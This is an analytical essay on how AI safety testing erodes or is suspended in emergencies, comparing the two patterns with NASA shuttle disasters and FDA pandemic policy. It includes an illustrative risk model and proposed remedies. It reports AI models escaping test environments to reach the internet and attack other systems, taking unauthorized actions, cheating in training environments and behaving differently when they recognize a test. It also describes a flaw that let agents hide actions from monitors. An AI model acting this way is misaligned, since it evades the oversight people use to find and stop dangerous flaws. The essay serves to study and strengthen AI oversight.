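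Checking that a model is isolated will also take time, which outside testers already lack. A team that has three days with a model and spends one on these checks loses a third of its testing time. In November, Anthropic reported that it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Tests that need the internet now depend on whether Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. If the suspended tests do not return, an emergency measure will have permanently narrowed what the company checks.

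### Weaknesses that existed before the emergency

Anthropic's account also describes problems that had been growing for months. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and reward, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use. These warnings resemble the routine signals that Vaughan described at NASA.

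In April, Anthropic stopped changing these environments for about a month, though no public incident had forced it to. It found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use and fixed them before reinstating the affected environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the reassignment as part of the response to the July incidents, but Anthropic says it was part of a security effort that began in early April.

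That effort mostly did not cover the company's safety tests, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic admits that it had mostly relied on each testing environment being configured correctly, with no second barrier if someone made a mistake. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward. No evidence suggests that these checks had once been stricter. They probably stayed the same and became inadequate as the models improved.

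To see what flawed training can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems more than Anthropic's released models did. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect checks on training contributed to the July incidents. The experiment makes this plausible but does not prove it, because it exposed the model to much more faulty training than a few environments that slip through review would.

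### The September pause

OpenAI's widest pause came in September, after a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with much of their use inside the company.

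While training was stopped, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. It had kept some connections after the Hugging Face incident for services such as logging and authentication, and the agents found ways to gain limited internet access through almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. It also reported that the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

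OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this 22 days later, on October 23. Until then, anyone relying on its public statements had no reason to think the pause was over.

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when it was safe to resume, and outsiders had not confirmed that its systems were secure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*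 (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, after its own researchers raised concerns that the model took unauthorized actions. A bad result stopped a product that the company wanted to sell, which is the purpose of a release test. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on November 17. The next day, the company cited GPT-6.1 as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

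### A delay without an incident

Exame reported that by late November, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees were telling Axios that unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced a general halt.

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company was holding off on the initial training of its next flagship model. The delay began in November and was to last six weeks or more, into January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to strengthen its safeguards first, and he said he would extend the delay if they were not good enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, so the company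 will recover some of the lost time.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to stop even if its rivals continued, but in November it delayed a major training run without waiting for them. It was therefore stricter than its rules required. The delay may have been easier to afford because Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier. Another company, or Anthropic in a worse year, might choose differently, and outsiders cannot enforce a voluntary delay.

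Amodei also announced that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. He suggested that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). A fixed wait could protect testing time from the ordinary schedule, although two weeks is shorter than the EU recommends for most evaluations.

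### The markers in each emergency

The table applies the five markers to the commercial emergencies and to the decisions that followed the 2026 incidents. It leaves out Anthropic's November delay because no shock triggered it.

| Case | One dated act? | Who took responsibility? | Trigger | Did the baseline move? | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code red and green lane, 2022–23 | Code red in December; separate plan for reviews | Pichai, for the code red | ChatGPT | Yes, toward accepting more risk | No known end date |
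| OpenAI's code red, December 2025 | Yes, a memo | Altman | Gemini 3 | No known change to tests | OpenAI expected it to end in January |
| OpenAI's pauses, July–August 2026 | No, several | The company | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's abilities | Yes, toward stricter rules | Partly; the largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic's halted tests, July–August 2026 | Several related halts | The company | Break-ins during tests | Yes, toward stricter rules | Yes, with new conditions |
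| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | The company | A model reached the internet | Yes, toward stricter rules | Yes, after 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | The company | Unauthorized behavior | No known change | OpenAI released a successor |

The first three markers fit both a company that stops training and one that skips a test, because both act after a shock, on a date that people can look up, and with someone taking responsibility. The markers were meant for decisions that reduce testing, so here we also need to ask whether the company went ahead with less evidence of safety or waited for more.

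In the safety emergencies, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, changed their rules and then resumed under stricter conditions, while Google, in its emergency, planned to move faster and accept more risk. OpenAI's code red falls in between because it brought a launch forward but had no known effect on the tests.

There are too few cases to support a general rule, and the companies control most of the evidence. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. If a company can keep a break-in secret for four months, it could probably keep a skipped test secret for longer. Pauses are also more likely to become public than waived tests, because companies have a reason to advertise their caution.

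### Has a government ever waived an AI release test?

No government appears to have issued a public order waiving an AI model's release test in a declared emergency. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an order could be secret and governments have had few such tests to waive. The FDA could suspend its review of antibody tests because the law already required that review. Most AI release tests come from a company's own framework, so a government that wanted a model quickly could ask for it, and the company could agree without a waiver.

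The closest public episode led to tighter restrictions on AI models, not looser ones. In June 2026, the Trump administration cracked down on Anthropic's models to avert a possible wave of AI hacking, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic suspended its latest models, soon after opening one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organizations. Dozens of security leaders warned that the government might be weakening American defenses, since the same models help defenders find and fix flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the crackdown set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

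In the imaginary company's story, officials use much the same argument to get an untested model during a major cyberattack. In June 2026, the defenders made this argument and the government favored caution. But no attack on that scale was under way, and officials might weigh it differently during one.

No case so far involves a war or a declared national emergency. In each of the safety emergencies of 2026, the danger came from the models, so stopping them was an obvious way to reduce it. In a war, the danger would come from an enemy, and officials could argue that more people died with every day of testing. A company's leaders might also find it much harder to refuse their own government than to disappoint their customers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions on safeguards, but nobody has yet seen how that works when a government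 asks for the model.

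## Which pattern is more dangerous, and can one lead to the other?

Gradual erosion is more dangerous if any release might contain a serious flaw, while emergency suspension is more dangerous if most of the risk is in the release a company rushes out during a crisis. A simple calculation shows how much it matters where the danger lies. The calculation treats the two patterns as separate, but the cases so far suggest that each can make the other more likely.

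### An illustrative model

This model uses invented numbers, so it cannot estimate any real company's risk. In it, a company makes ten releases, each with a 2 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A full test misses 10 percent of these flaws, and a test with a fraction *h* of the full effort misses 0.1^*h* of them. A test at half effort misses 0.1^0.5, or about 32 percent, and a test with no effort misses all of them.

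To find the expected number of missed flaws, multiply each release's chance of a flaw by the share that its test misses, and add up the results:

- Full testing throughout: 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.020
- Nine full tests and none on the tenth release: 9 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.038
- Effort that falls by a fifth at each release after the first: 0.02 × (0.1^1 + 0.1^0.8 + 0.1^0.64 + … + 0.1^0.134) ≈ 0.085

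Among 1,000 such companies, about 20 dangerous flaws would get past full testing, 38 past testing with one suspension, and 85 past eroding tests. Erosion does worst because its last few tests catch so few flaws. By the tenth release, the company puts in 13 percent of the original effort and misses 73 percent of flaws.

This comparison probably understates the danger of suspension, because people want a new model in a crisis when it can do something older models cannot. Suppose the tenth release has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, ten times the chance for each of the others.

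| Testing | Every release has a 2% chance of a flaw | The tenth has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Suspended for the tenth release | 0.038 | 0.218 |
| Eroding by a fifth each time | 0.085 | 0.217 |

The two patterns are now almost equally dangerous. If the tenth release were riskier still, suspension would be worse, but by at most about 36 percent. The eroded test would have caught only 27 percent of the tenth release's flaws, so even a company that never suspends a test has little protection by then.

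The result depends heavily on how quickly testing erodes. If effort falls by 15 percent each time and every release has a 2 percent chance of a flaw, the expected number of missed flaws is about 0.067. If effort falls by 5 percent, the number is about 0.033, slightly better than one suspension. Erosion and a single suspension lead to the same expected number of missed flaws at a rate between 6 and 7 percent. But if the company that suspended one test returns to full testing and the other keeps cutting by 5 percent, erosion becomes worse by the twelfth release.

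### What the numbers leave out

The model assumes that flaws are independent, but a company builds each AI system with much of the same data and methods as the last. If systems inherit flaws, a single suspension is less dangerous than it looks, because the full test on the ninth release may already have found a flaw that the tenth would have inherited. Inheritance reduces the danger of erosion less, because a flaw that first appears in a late release is only tested weakly.

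The model also counts every missed flaw equally, whether the flaw leads an AI system to give bad advice or to help someone start a pandemic. A company can withdraw the system in either case, but that would not undo the pandemic. If one release could cause irreversible harm, skipping its test could matter more than weakening the tests on all the others.

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. If this hides half of all dangerous flaws from any test, and each release has a 2 percent chance of such a flaw, the expected number of missed flaws rises to 0.110 for full testing, 0.119 for one suspension and 0.142 for erosion. Full testing would then miss more flaws than eroding tests did in the original calculation. For a company in this position, inventing better tests would do more good than preventing either pattern.

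Finally, the model does not include what the company gains by testing less. In a real emergency, an early release might save lives. Routine erosion usually brings only a slightly earlier launch or lower costs, so it is harder to justify even when it does less damage.

### Can one waiver become the new baseline?

An exception can turn into erosion if people treat it as the starting point for the next decision. Many of NASA's exceptions lasted, including the 1983 waiver for the booster joint. NASA's second shuttle disaster came in February 2003, when Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 entries on NASA's list of critical items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Of these, 3,233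 had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review.

Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005), a Florida Today newspaper article, gives a lower count of 1,672 waivers for critical systems, still twice as many as when Challenger was launched. NASA had therefore added exceptions faster than it removed them, though the shuttle had not necessarily become twice as dangerous, because one type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers.

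These waivers are evidence that exceptions last, but most of them probably had nothing to do with an emergency. The FDA's policies on COVID-19 tests are better evidence about emergencies. The agency restored review of commercial antibody tests within weeks but left its exception for diagnostic tests in place for much longer. So an emergency exception can last long after the reason for it has weakened, but it does not always do so.

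Among AI companies, Google's planned "green lane" is the closest example. The evidence from OpenAI is weaker because nobody has shown that GPT-4o's rushed schedule became the standard for later releases.

### Can erosion leave people unable to refuse?

An organization that has accepted a problem for years may have stopped collecting the evidence its engineers would need to stop a launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers realized in 1985 that they needed data on how cold affected O-ring erosion. The work stayed "on the back burner" because NASA had classified the erosion as an acceptable risk and thought such cold weather unlikely to return. The night before Challenger's launch, the engineers still could not say how much more damage the cold would cause.

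Something similar happened during Columbia's last flight. NASA had accepted foam strikes as a maintenance problem and had never tested what foam from that part of the tank would do to the front edge of a wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, even though the foam was 400 times larger than the debris Crater was designed for. The engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need," which was very hard to do without the photographs.

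Both cases support this link, although the pressure came from NASA's schedule rather than an outside emergency. Missing data would probably hinder people at least as much in an emergency, when they have less time to find it. But a suspension can happen without erosion. The FDA had a demanding review process in early 2020 and suspended it anyway.

Erosion could also make suspension easier by reducing how much a company would lose by skipping a test. In the illustrative model, each release has a 2 percent chance of a flaw. If the first nine tests were full, skipping the tenth adds 0.018 to the expected number of missed flaws. If testing has been eroding by a fifth at each release, skipping the tenth adds only about 0.005, because so little of the test is left. An official who asks the company to skip it can then correctly argue that the company would not learn much from it.

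AI testing may be approaching this position in places. If a government had demanded GPT-6.1 Astra in the week that Apollo tested it, Apollo's inconclusive results would have been little use to anyone who wanted to refuse. But OpenAI's own researchers found enough wrong with Astra for the company to shelve it. A company may therefore have the evidence to refuse even when outsiders have run only short tests, although it may be the only one that has it.

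### Do standards recover after a disaster?

A disaster can lead an organization to restore a standard, which may then erode again. After Challenger, NASA reorganized its safety program and adopted many of the Rogers Commission's recommendations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers later undid these changes. They transferred more work to contractors while cutting the staff who oversaw it, assuming that contractors would take over responsibility for safety.

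The Board explains that after a public failure, leaders put money and attention into safety at the expense of other goals. As the crisis recedes, people forget it, and outside pressure pushes the organization back toward its old priorities. NASA's record also seemed to justify relaxing, because the agency flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a shuttle. By the calculation applied earlier to the first 24 flights, even that record could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a loss rate of about one in 30.

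Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated this cycle in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. In their simplest simulation, success makes people complacent and budget cuts reduce safety work, but accidents usually take years to follow. The delay makes the cuts look harmless and encourages more of them. Risk therefore rises and falls in cycles, climbing while the program looks successful. They advise examining safety most closely at that time. The simulation helps check that the explanation is coherent, but it is not independent evidence, because the researchers developed it from a diagram they drew to explain the loss of Columbia.

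The Board expected the cycle to repeat. Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the Board had "no confidence" in the shuttle's safety beyond a few years if NASA relied only on "renewed post-accident vigilance". Kelly reports that NASA did act on the waivers, reducing them from nearly 6,000 to about 500 in a two-year review. Many of those removed were duplicates or covered parts that no longer flew, so safety did not improve in proportion, but managers could now see which waivers mattered.

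OpenAI's stricter training rules after the Hugging Face break-in fit the first half of the cycle. The rules are only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether the second half will follow.

Relying on disasters to correct AI testing would also be dangerous. Barkett and colleagues point out that, in the accidents they studied, investigators could work out what had gone wrong, and organizations survived to change their practices. They warn that people may not be able to recover from a large enough AI failure, or understand it well enough to learn from it. The first two links could then still operate, but there would be no recovery.

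### Which pattern is easier to notice?

A suspension is easier to notice than gradual erosion if someone announces it. A company can keep a skipped test secret, but at least some of its employees will know about it.

People can take part in erosion without noticing it. NASA had the data on O-ring damage, but the Rogers Commission found that nobody had analyzed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at Marshall, said that once someone assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page". NASA had also made the trend harder for senior managers to see in 1983, when it stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle program's managers in Houston. The official who proposed the change later said he was trying to streamline the system for routine operations. In 1984 and 1985, the only copy of each monthly problem report that Marshall sent to Houston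 went to an engineer in flight control.

The records were still poor 17 years later. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had formally declared them anomalies, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this concealed how common the strikes were. If events are recorded only when someone judges them abnormal, the record will miss those that people have come to see as normal.

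Waivers can also hide risks when there are too many of them. Kelly quotes an earlier independent review of the shuttle program, which said that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the risks of each launch "invisible" to managers. Although each waiver was in writing, nobody could keep thousands of them in mind.

### Remedies, and where they fail

The obvious way to protect against erosion is to write down a fixed baseline, measure each release against it in the same way, and record the results. The usual remedies for suspension are a named person who signs off on the exception, an expiry date, and a later review. Each approach has a weakness against the other pattern.

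| Remedy | Intended for | Weakness against the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed written baseline | Erosion | Leaders can openly set it aside in a crisis |
| Trend records | Erosion | One skipped test is not a trend, and the record comes after the release |
| Named signatory | Suspension | Nobody has to sign if testing shrinks without a waiver |
| Expiry date | Suspension | A gradual decline has no exception that could expire |
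| Later review | Suspension | Reviewers may compare a release only with the one before it |

The remedies for suspension can fail even when suspension is the problem. A signature helps if it makes one person answerable, but NASA's readiness reviews collected signatures from everyone responsible, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed in effect made nobody accountable. Expiry dates fail if the people who want the exception can extend it. After a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after the flight on which Columbia was lost.

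A later review is of little use if releases continue before it is finished. In April 1984, after hot gas damaged two O-rings on one flight, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the booster joints. According to the Rogers Commission, the answer was due by the end of May. Thiokol produced a plan that month but did not give its final answer until August 1985, and the shuttle flew eight times in between. For an AI model released in an emergency, the most useful review would be the test the company skipped, run as soon as possible, with the next release on hold until it is complete.

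Taking control of the standard away from the people who have to meet the schedule could help against both patterns. The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to own the requirements and decide on every waiver. As board member Stephen Turcotte put it in Warwick's article, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". Barkett and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies make the authority to halt a release independent of the authority to ship it. They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing, which would leave a record even when nobody signs a waiver.

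When Dulac and colleagues added a version of NASA's new authority to their simulation, risk fell substantially. But they modeled the authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for those who make safety decisions, so the result mostly shows that these changes would help if NASA achieved them. They also list ways such an authority could fail, for example by approving unsafe decisions or by taking so long that it loses support. Delay would be especially serious in an emergency, because leaders who cannot get an answer in time will be tempted to bypass the authority.

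A company could reduce that temptation by preparing a short emergency test in advance, much as FDA officials later proposed for the next outbreak. In the illustrative model, a test using a quarter of the full effort catches about 44 percent of flaws. If the crisis release has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw, this test would reduce the chance of missing one from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

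But the diminishing returns that make a short test worthwhile also make the first cuts to the full test look harmless. Cutting effort by a fifth raises the share of missed flaws from 10 percent to about 16 percent, and most releases would have no flaw to miss. Once a company has an approved short test, its managers may ask why an ordinary release needs the full test. To prevent this, the company would have to allow the short test only in emergencies declared by someone outside the release team, and still run the full test afterward.
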